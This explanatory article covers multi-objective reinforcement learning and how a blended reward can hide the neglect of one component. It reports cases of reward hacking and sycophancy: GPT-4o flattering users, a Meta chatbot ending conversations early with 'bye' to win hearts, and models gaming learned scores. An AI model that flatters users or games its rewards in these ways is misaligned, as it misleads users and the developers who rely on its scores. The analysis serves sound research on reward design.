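# How an agent trained on several rewards can neglect one of them

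## What does it mean to train one agent on several rewards at once?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use it for game-playing programs, robots and language models, and they usually want more than one thing from the result. For example, they may want a chatbot to give answers that are both correct and short, or a robot arm to open both doors and drawers. They commonly give each goal its own score, combine the scores into a single number, and train the agent to raise that number. The combined number can rise even when one of the scores stays flat or falls.

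### How scoring changes an agent

An agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In current systems, the policy is a neural network. For a robot arm, the situation is the positions of the arm and the objects around it, and an action is a movement. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A rollout is one complete attempt, such as one answer to a question.

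The return is the total reward that the agent collects over a rollout. The standard version, which *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) uses, multiplies later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less than early ones. Language models often receive a single score once the answer is complete, and the return is then just that score. For this case, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) defines the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the training prompts and the policy's sampled answers.

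Training algorithms use a rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the policy's usual result. The raw score is not enough, because seven points out of ten may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The update makes the actions in a rollout more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Training repeatedly samples rollouts, scores them, computes their advantages and slightly changes the network's parameters.

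Algorithms differ in how they estimate the "usual result". An older and widely used method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network, samples several answers to the same question and takes their average score as the yardstick. For answer i in a group of G answers with scores R_1 to R_G, the advantage is

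A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, ..., R_G)) / std(R_1, ..., R_G)

GRPO subtracts the group mean from the answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the mean). The resulting value is positive if the answer scored above its group's mean and negative if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model.

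The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 answers per question in *DeepSeek-R1*, its report on a reasoning model of that name. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If eight of the 16 are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation thus amplifies questions on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If all 16 answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

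### Several scores for one answer, or several tasks in one network

"Training on several rewards" covers two different arrangements. Both end in a weighted sum, which makes them easy to confuse.

In one arrangement, several rewards score the same behaviour. Each answer receives, say, a score for correctness and a score for brevity, and the developer adds them up:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

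Here r1 to rn are the reward components, w1 to wn are weights that the developer chooses, and R is the blended reward. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor of its main model, on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The format reward checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), existing work generally adopts the straightforward strategy of summing all components and applying GRPO to the sum.

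*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of a component contributes to the total. Hayes and colleagues warn that a developer who wants to double a power station's average output cannot simply double the reward for output, because the relation between weights and results may be non-linear.

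In the other arrangement, the agent learns several tasks with one shared network. A rollout belongs to a single task and only that task's reward scores it. The developer is interested in the average return over tasks:

J = p1·J1 + p2·J2 + ... + pn·Jn

J1 to Jn are the average returns on the separate tasks, and p1 to pn are the shares of the training rollouts that come from each. The shares add up to 1 and act as weights. If a developer draws 90 percent of the rollouts from programming questions and 10 percent from translation, a one-point gain on programming adds nine times as much to J as a one-point gain on translation. Equal shares are a common default. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) assumes a uniform distribution over tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and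 Hanna, 2026) gives the unweighted average over tasks as the field's standard objective. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an unweighted sum for language-model agents, and the same policy maximizes both the sum and the average.

The arrangements differ in where a conflict can come from. When several rewards score one answer, the conflict may lie in the answer itself. A full explanation of a proof cannot also be ten words long, however large the network is. With separate tasks, the same robot can open a door and then open a drawer an hour later. Corrado and colleagues add a task label to the input, so their policy can in principle behave completely differently on each task. The tasks then conflict only because they share parameters and training data. The problem is harder without the label, as with the PopArt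 agent, which gets no task index as an input and has to act on what it observes in the environment.

Rescaling a reward also has different effects depending on whether each task has its own reward or several rewards are blended into one. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so multiplying all of one task's scores by ten leaves that task's advantages unchanged, because the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor. Multiplying one component of a blended reward by ten does change the advantages, because that component then counts for more in the sum.

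Real training runs often contain both arrangements. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, reasoning questions earned rule-based rewards and general requests earned scores from learned models of helpfulness or safety. A reward for keeping to one language applied to both kinds of prompt. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) treats the distinction as partly a matter of description, since multi-task learning can be cast as a multi-objective problem, but it reserves its own method for a single policy that must trade off objectives.

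### When a loss counts as neglect

A component is neglected if it stalls or falls while the blended reward rises, and the designer did not intend this. In the multi-task arrangement, each task's return takes the place of a component. Designers often want to give up some of one component to gain on another, so a loss is an intended trade-off if the designer would have accepted the result after seeing every component separately. A component that stays level because it is already close to its maximum is not neglected.

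DeepSeek-AI's models tended to mix languages, such as English and Chinese, within one chain of reasoning, so the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency got steadily worse without the reward but held steady with it. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed comparable and the coding score dropped slightly. The developers accepted this loss and kept the reward because people find the output easier to read. Corrado and colleagues' method lets the user make this kind of decision in advance, by setting a lower target for some tasks when tasks conflict.

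Other results are harder to classify. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on the sum of its rewards. It tested the model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, before and after training.

| GPQA result, percent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the required format | 47.99 | 87.95 |
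| Correct answers | 33.93 | 29.91 |
| Answers both correct and in the required format | 16.52 | 27.46 |

A designer whose software can only read well-formatted answers would probably accept this result, because the share of answers that are both usable and correct rose by eleven points, but one who wanted a model that knows more science would not, because accuracy fell by four points. These benchmark scores are from before and after training, so we can't tell from them when accuracy fell. It fell only on the harder questions. On ScienceQA, where the model already answered 81.78 percent of questions correctly, accuracy rose to 83.55 percent.

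The designer's answer is less reliable than the test implies. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers who write a reward are guessing at the preferences of the people who should make the decision, such as a government that has to balance flood risk against irrigation. An engineer may accept a loss that those people would have refused.

Neglect overlaps with reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward. DeepSeek-AI observed reward hacking with its learned helpfulness score, which kept rising during training while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems fell. Neglect can occur even when each component of the reward is accurate, because adding them together can cause the harm. Liu and colleagues also call this "reward hacking".

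### Why the total hides the loss

Developers usually follow a training run by looking at a curve of the average reward, which can hide a decline on one task. In the run by Liang and colleagues, the overall score, which averages the three measures above over both benchmarks, rose from 43.60 to 68.71 even though GPQA accuracy fell. A decline on one task is easier to miss when there are many tasks. Suppose an agent trains on ten tasks in equal shares, and its success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent on nine of them but drops from 30 percent to zero on the tenth. The average still rises from 48 to 81 percent. Corrado and colleagues abandon the average as a goal because an agent can reach a high aggregate return by excelling on easy tasks while doing poorly on others.

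The training algorithm has no more information than the developer who watches the curve. Take four answers to one question, scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for brevity, with equal weights:

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Blended reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
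| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The algorithm treats the long correct answer and the short wrong one identically. After the rewards are added, no later step can recover which component produced the point. Weighting correctness more heavily separates the two answers (with a weight of 2, their advantages become +0.45 and −0.45), but the algorithm still uses one number per answer and has no rule to stop either component from falling.

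Developers often correct the reward by hand. According to Hayes and colleagues, they usually assign rewards and penalties, train the agent, watch how it behaves, and rewrite the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind because the developer tries only a few of the possible combinations of rewards and penalties and may stop at the first tolerable one. The process also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Sometimes users notice it first, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. A single score also makes it hard to find out what went wrong. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot destroys a vase, and its value function shows only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. Separate values could have shown the owner a trade-off they can judge, in which swerving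 saves the vase at a 0.5 percent higher risk of bumping into the dog.

### Three possible causes

The same pair of curves, total up and one component down, can arise in three ways.

**The blended reward is higher when the agent neglects one component.** Suppose a careful policy gets 80 percent of its answers right and keeps 40 percent of them short, while a terse policy gets 30 percent right and keeps all of them short. With a weight of 1 on each component, the careful policy averages a reward of 1.2 per answer and the terse one 1.3. Between these two, training that works perfectly will produce the terse policy. Both policies may lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no component can improve without a loss on another. The problem is the choice of weights or the decision to add the scores.

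**A better policy exists, but training does not find it.** That policy would keep the neglected component and also earn a higher total, but the sequence of updates leads to a different policy. Liu and colleagues report that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights, and that even large differences in weight may not correct this. Hu and colleagues observed that in multi-task training, a policy can settle early into nearly fixed behaviour on easy tasks, which reduces the exploration that harder tasks still need. Corrado and colleagues attribute the problem to how the data is divided, since equal shares give easy tasks more practice than they need and hard tasks too little.

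**The shared network cannot do both jobs well.** Corrado and colleagues give limited model capacity and conflicting objectives as reasons an agent may be unable to reach all its targets together. Even a network with enough capacity can get worse at one task while it learns another. *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Somerville Roberts and Di, 2023) calls this task interference or negative transfer. It is hard to classify as a failure of the network or a failure of training, and a training curve alone will not show which it is.

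Some comparisons can narrow down the cause. If someone can find a policy that still does well on the neglected component and earns a higher blended reward than the trained agent, the blended reward is not the cause. If the network learns a task well when trained on it alone, and a larger network learns it well alongside the other tasks, limited capacity is the more likely explanation. These causes need different fixes. Changing the reward weights can correct a blended reward that is highest for the wrong policy, but it doesn't add capacity to a network that is too small.

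## Has a model in practice gained on one reward by giving up another?

Models have gained on one reward by giving up another, although few developers publish enough to prove it. The clearest evidence comes from Meta, which trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on one reward. As the weight rose, users showed more approval and helpfulness scores fell. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached far more people, but the company has not published a comparison that would isolate the cause. A step-by-step record of a small search agent also shows its reward rising while its accuracy fell, but this evidence rests on one developer's account.

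### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added another signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback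 sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a new signal can lead training to favor flattery even though the old signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer still leads by 0.05 points. If the weight is 1, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, so training makes flattery more frequent.

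The model lost its resistance to flattery, but it is less clear that its score on any reward component fell. OpenAI wrote that the primary signal had less influence, but the model's score on that signal could still have stayed level or even risen. OpenAI's account does not suggest that resistance to flattery was scored separately. It seems to have been a by-product of the primary signal, so the case only loosely fits the definition of a neglected component.

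Before the launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat). OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users receives the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. One candidate, which staff called HH, stood out in these tests, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

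The A/B tests were a weak check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in these tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to flatter users for approval would do well on such a test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said after talking to the model that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though the company maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. The company launched the model because users in the tests had liked it, and later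 called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Several explanations remain open. OpenAI calls its account an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the result. It has not published the reward weights or an ablation, in which the model would be retrained with one of the changes left out. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April. Hill and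 Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined what went into HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These accounts agree, but they all come from within OpenAI.

The version OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Since GG was already flattering users before the new reward was added in April, that reward can explain at most the increase in flattery from GG to HH. OpenAI still returned to GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Accepting some flattery to keep those gains was closer to an intended trade-off.

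### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart on an answer, which they do for about 0.1 percent of messages. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and used its prediction as a reward alongside learned scores for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

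| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users, against baseline | Helpfulness score, against baseline | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from a live test with at least a million prompts per version. The aggressive version's gain is clearly above zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 37 percent. The moderate version's interval is about 1 to 19 percent, so its true gain could be very small. Safety scores also fell by a similar amount in both versions. Users rarely reward a refusal, even when refusing is right, and Han and colleagues found that the heart model sometimes penalized valid refusals.

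The "bye" column shows reward hacking on the heart component itself. People tend to give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations before the user was finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of the extra hearts may therefore come from more farewells rather than better conversations.

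Han and colleagues tracked hearts, helpfulness and safety separately, so they could see what the model lost as it gained hearts, and they judged that the moderate version struck the better balance. In their introduction, they report up to 28 percent more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with 28 percent more hearts had a helpfulness score 16 percent lower.

The heart weight almost certainly caused the difference in helpfulness, because Han and colleagues changed nothing else on purpose. How it did so is less certain. Each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, so hearts and helpfulness affected each other only through the shared network. Adding the heart reward also raised the sum of the weights from 1.0 to 1.3. If the weights act as shares of a fixed amount of training, helpfulness's share fell from 70 percent to 54 percent, and it may have suffered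 from less practice rather than from any conflict with hearts. Han and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They describe the optimization budget as constant, and they generally found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated. A run that put the same extra weight on an unrelated task would help separate the two explanations.

The size of the loss is also hard to interpret. The helpfulness figures compare the heart-trained versions with the baseline after training, so helpfulness may have improved in all three, but less in the two heart-trained versions. In that case, the heart reward would still have limited the improvement, but the model would not have become less helpful. The scores also seem to come from a learned reward model, and a 16 percent lower score on such a scale doesn't mean that people would find 16 percent fewer answers helpful.

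### A search agent that earned more and answered worse

Verma's self-published book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline from a much smaller system, a language model with 4 billion parameters that answered factual questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. Verma first rewarded the agent only for F1, which measures word overlap between its answer and the reference answer and gives partial credit. The results levelled off. F1 also could not distinguish an agent that looked things up from one that answered from memory and was right equally often.

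Verma therefore added four components to teach good search habits:

R = F1 + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions

The grounding reward goes to answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages. The three penalties apply to the number of searches, repeated or near-identical queries, and malformed commands. Each component counts whether or not the answer is correct, so a wrong answer that closely follows the wording of a retrieved passage after a single search still earns some reward.

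| Training step | Training reward | Exact match on held-out questions | What else Verma recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving, searches under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Answers growing until the length limit cut them off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Maximum length doubled beforehand |

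Exact match is the share of answers that agree fully with the reference. By this measure the agent lost correctness, the purpose of the training, while the training reward on the dashboard looked good. Verma writes that the problem ruined a real training run before anyone noticed it.

According to the book's text, reward and accuracy diverged at about step 1,302, but its table shows that accuracy had already fallen by almost seven points at step 1,000. The change at step 1,302 looks like a separate breakdown, in which the agent produced longer and longer outputs. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse happened again. Verma therefore concludes that the structure of the reward was at fault.

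The doubled limit makes the old limit an unlikely cause of the breakdown, but it is little help in explaining the earlier fall in accuracy, which the table shows before any trouble with length. Verma's other runs suggest that adding up the components was not enough to cause the breakdown. A run rewarded on F1 alone collapsed too, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. Another run with a plain sum survived, but it performed worse than the repaired agent, which earned the extra components only to the extent that its answer was correct. Loss of exploration is another possible cause of the breakdown. In one version of the agent, entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and learning stalled. The summed reward is therefore a better explanation for the lower accuracy than for the collapse.

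Verma's claim that the agent learned to "search a lot" doesn't fit the table either, which shows about one search per question at step 1,000. The penalties also lowered the reward for every further search, so it seems more likely that the agent learned to limit its searches. That would avoid penalties on every question but hurt accuracy on questions that need two facts from two separate searches. Allowing more searches had helped with such questions in Verma's setup, where raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on them by about 15 points. The table gives only averages over all question sets, so it can't confirm this explanation.

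Even the 6.9-point fall in accuracy is uncertain. The table doesn't give the number of test questions, but Verma at first compared checkpoints (saved versions of the model) in this project on about 36 questions per dataset. If each average comes from six such sets, or 216 questions, and the two measurements are independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is about 8 points from sampling alone, slightly more than the fall itself. Using the same questions both times would probably narrow that margin. Changes in the test procedure can matter just as much. Verma reports that two later evaluations of a single checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and has not explained the difference.

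Another limitation is that Verma's reward included F1 on training questions, but the score that fell was exact match on other questions. One record in the book shows an answer that begins "Ouagadougou is the capital" and scores zero on exact match but 0.31 on F1. An agent that drifted towards full sentences could lose exact matches while still giving correct answers. It could also have kept improving on its training questions while getting worse on new ones. F1 scores over the course of training would help to decide between these explanations, but the table does not include them. This was a single project on one small model, so it is best read as an illustration of how the failure can look to someone running such a project.

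There is better evidence for one step in Verma's explanation, that a model can earn the secondary rewards on wrong answers. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) tracked how reward was distributed when a model was trained both to answer correctly and to use the requested language. When the two rewards were simply added, wrong answers received between 44 and 82 percent of the total reward, and the quality of their language rose to nearly 100 percent. These figures show that the model earned the language reward without solving the task, but not that this reward made it solve fewer tasks.

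### Losses that no reward measured

In the cases from Meta and Verma, the developer rewarded the quality that declined. A model can also lose an ability that isn't rewarded. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, the share of answers in the requested language fell to 8.7 percent in the run without a language reward, compared with 99.8 percent in the run with one. GPT-4o may partly be an example of this, since OpenAI doesn't mention a separate reward for resisting flattery.

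Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, found a large loss of this kind in a multilingual model from the company Gnani.AI. After training with GRPO, the model gained 36.07 points on MATH, a mathematics test, but lost 19.32 F1 points on a reading comprehension test in Indian languages. Its scores on the same kind of test in English improved. But most of the MATH gain coincided with the model putting its final answer in the required box more often, and accuracy among the boxed answers hardly changed.

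A second run from the same starting point added training on instructions in Indian languages and a reward that took language into account. The model recovered the lost scores on the Indian-language tasks and kept the gain on MATH. But it still did not reliably write in the right script, and it did worse on competition mathematics and code.

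## When does the blended reward itself favour giving up one component?

Even if training always finds the policy with the highest blended reward, one component can still end up close to zero, because giving it up may produce the highest total. Whether this happens depends on how much of one component the agent must sacrifice to gain on another, and on how much weight each component has in the blend.

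### Weights as exchange rates

If the blended reward is 0.8·A + 0.2·B, one point of A is worth four points of B. An agent that can gain one point of A by giving up three points of B raises its total by 0.2, so a perfectly trained agent will make that trade. If the same gain requires giving up five points of B, the total falls by 0.2 and the agent keeps B. The weight of 0.2 does not reserve any of the agent's effort for B, although a designer may think it reserves a fifth.

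How much a component counts also depends on its units. If a delivery robot loses 0.2 points for every minute of delay and the developer switches the clock to seconds without changing the weight, delay counts sixty times as much. Similarly, a component that runs from 0 to 100 will usually outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1 at the same weight. A component's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the agent's behaviour can change its score. If every policy the agent can reach scores between 0.90 and 0.92 on B, a weight of 0.2 lets B change the total by at most 0.004.

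*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a weight chosen with the scores' range in mind. Its search agents earn an F1 score for their answer plus a bonus for progress in retrieving the right evidence. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25. An answer with an F1 of 1 always outranks one with an F1 of 0, since the first earns at least 1 and the second at most 0.25. The bonus can still reverse smaller differences. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 and full retrieval earns 0.75, more than an answer with an F1 of 0.7 and no retrieval. Before training with the bonus, the researchers applied several weights to saved attempts (3,840 in the main sample) and counted how often the bonus changed which of two answers ranked higher.

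Training maximizes average reward, so a reward that always ranks a fully correct answer above a fully wrong one can still favour a policy with lower average F1. Suppose the total reward is F1 plus 0.25 times the retrieval score. A policy that averages 0.80 on F1 and 0.40 on retrieval gets a total of 0.90, while one that averages 0.70 and 0.90 gets 0.925. Perfect training would produce the second policy, giving up ten points of F1.

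### How the returns to effort decide the outcome

The task determines whether the agent can make such a trade. For example, a cleaning robot might have one hour, and spend a share x of it on the dishes and the rest, 1 − x, on the floor. Its scores for the dishes, A, and for the floor, B, each range from 0 to 1.

Suppose first that the returns diminish, because the first few minutes remove most of the dirt. Let A = √x and B = √(1 − x), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

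R(x) = 0.8·√x + 0.2·√(1 − x)

The total is highest where a little more time would add equally much on either job:

0.4/√x = 0.1/√(1 − x), which gives x = 16/17

Under the best policy, the robot spends about 56 and a half minutes on the dishes and three and a half on the floor. It scores 0.97 for the dishes and 0.24 for the floor, for a total of 0.825. If it never touched the floor, the total would be 0.800, only about 3 percent lower. Because the difference is so small, even a slight failure of training could lead the robot to neglect the floor entirely.

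The designer can fix this case by changing the weights. Weights of 0.63 and 0.37 give scores of 0.86 for the dishes and 0.51 for the floor, and other weights give any balance in between.

The robot keeps sweeping in this example partly because the square root is very steep near zero. The first seconds on the floor bring a large gain, so the best policy includes some sweeping however small its positive weight. With gentler diminishing returns, a small positive weight may not be enough. Let A = ln(1 + x) and B = ln(2 − x), where ln is the natural logarithm, and keep the weights at 0.8 and 0.2. If the robot spends the whole hour on the dishes, its last moments there add to the total at a rate of 0.4, while its first moments on the floor would add only 0.2, so the best policy is not to sweep at all.

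Linear returns make the outcome more extreme. If every minute on a job is worth the same, so that A = x and B = 1 − x, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 are enough to make a full hour on the dishes the robot's best choice. Swapping the weights makes a full hour on the floor best. With equal weights, every division of the hour earns the same total, so no choice of weights makes an even split better than the alternatives.

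Returns can also increase, for example when the robot has to spend most of its time on a job fetching tools before it gets much done. Let A = x² and B = (1 − x)², where x is the share of the hour spent on the first job, with a weight of 1 on each. Spending the whole hour on either job earns 1, while an even split earns 0.5, because half an hour on a job yields a quarter of its full score. The robot that maximises the blended reward therefore does only one job, even though the designer weighted both equally.

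The same nearly equal weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give these results:

| Returns to effort | Best share of time on dishes | Dishes score | Floor score | Best total | Total with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (square root) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Increasing (square) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

A developer rarely knows which row applies. The weights look equally fair in all three rows, and whether they produce a balanced agent depends only on the task.

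### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A picture shows why changing the weights works in only some of these cases. In the cleaning example, every way of dividing the hour lies on the Pareto front, because a cleaner floor always means dirtier dishes.

Draw the dishes score along the horizontal axis and the floor score along the vertical axis, so that each policy becomes a point. All points with the same blended reward c lie on a straight line:

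w_A·A + w_B·B = c

The ratio of the weights sets the slope of the line, and a higher total moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope. Perfect training reaches the highest line that still touches an achievable point, and that point is the best policy.

With the square-root returns, the possible outcomes form a quarter circle that curves outwards. Changing the weights tilts the line and moves the point of contact smoothly along the curve. With linear returns, the front is a straight line between the two extremes, so the moving line last touches one end, unless its slope matches the front's exactly, in which case it touches the whole front. With increasing returns, the front curves inwards, so the line last touches one of the two ends, whatever its slope.

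The convex hull of a set of points is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. A weighted sum can select only outcomes on its outer edge. Under increasing returns, the even split lies inside the hull, with a score of 0.25 on each job and a total of 0.25·(w_A + w_B). The better of the two extremes earns the larger of the two weights, which is at least 0.5·(w_A + w_B), so it always earns at least twice as much as the even split. Yet the even split is on the Pareto front and might be exactly what the robot's owner wants.

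*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives a small example with random outcomes, called Space Traders. A ship has to deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route that is slow but safe, a direct route on which pirates stop it one time in ten, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails 15 percent of the time. One component rewards a completed mission and the other penalizes time. Five of the nine fixed plans lie on the Pareto front. The last column, calculated from the averages in the other columns, shows how many units of time a completed mission must be worth for each plan to earn the highest total.

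| Outward leg, return leg | Missions completed | Average time | Highest total if a completed mission is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport, teleport | 72.25% | 0 | Less than 66.7 |
| Direct, teleport | 76.5% | 5.5 | Never |
| Teleport, indirect | 85% | 8.5 | 66.7 to 90 |
| Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 | Never |
| Indirect, indirect | 100% | 22 | More than 90 |

The user in the example wants the fastest plan that succeeds at least 88 percent of the time. Among the fixed plans, that is to fly direct and return by the indirect route, but no weights lead to it. As the weight on success rises, the ship's success rate jumps from 85 percent to 100 percent, and its average time rises from 8.5 to 22. The units also matter. If each component has a weight of 1, the ship teleports both ways and loses more than a quarter of its missions, because success can add at most 1 to the total and time can subtract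 22.

### What changes if the agent may act at random

The missing plans matter less if the agent is allowed to choose between policies at random. Under increasing returns, the cleaning robot could toss a coin each day and spend the whole hour on whichever job comes up. Over many days it would average 0.5 on each job, twice what it scores by splitting the hour evenly. In Space Traders, a ship that picks "teleport, indirect" with probability 0.65 and "indirect, indirect" with probability 0.35 completes 90.25 percent of its missions in an average time of 13.225, which is better than the missing plan on both components.

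Mixing policies removes any dent in the front, because a mix of two policies has an average return on the straight line between their returns. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) relies on a general result from Lu and colleagues (2023): if the agent may use any stationary policy (one whose choices depend only on the current situation and may be random), the set of achievable average returns is convex. Every policy on the Pareto front is then optimal for some choice of weights.

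But a policy can be optimal for some weights without being the only optimal one. When a completed mission is worth 90 units of time, "teleport, indirect", "indirect, indirect" and every mixture of the two earn the same total of 68. At 89 only "teleport, indirect" is optimal, and at 91 only "indirect, indirect" is. The useful mixture never earns a higher blended reward than both of the plans it combines, so a developer can't count on training to produce it.

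An average can also hide neglect that occurs in every episode. The coin-tossing robot has good averages on both jobs, yet each day it leaves either the dishes or the floor untouched. The same could happen with language models, since they already choose their words at random. A model might give correct but very long answers half the time and short but wrong ones the other half, and its averages for correctness and brevity would both look tolerable.

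Whether this is acceptable depends on who bears the result. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish users who care about the average over many episodes from users who care about each one. A trading company can absorb some lost missions if its average is good. A patient is treated once, and gains nothing from other patients having received a different balance between cure and side effects. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, note that people often prefer policies without randomness for reasons of safety, accountability or interpretability. If designers accept only such policies, the front may have dents again, leaving some compromises that no weighted sum can reach.

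### A test on two small environments

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how many of these compromises different methods find in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point with every step. More distant treasures are worth more. In the version they used, the Pareto front has ten solutions, one per treasure, and sags inwards along its whole length.

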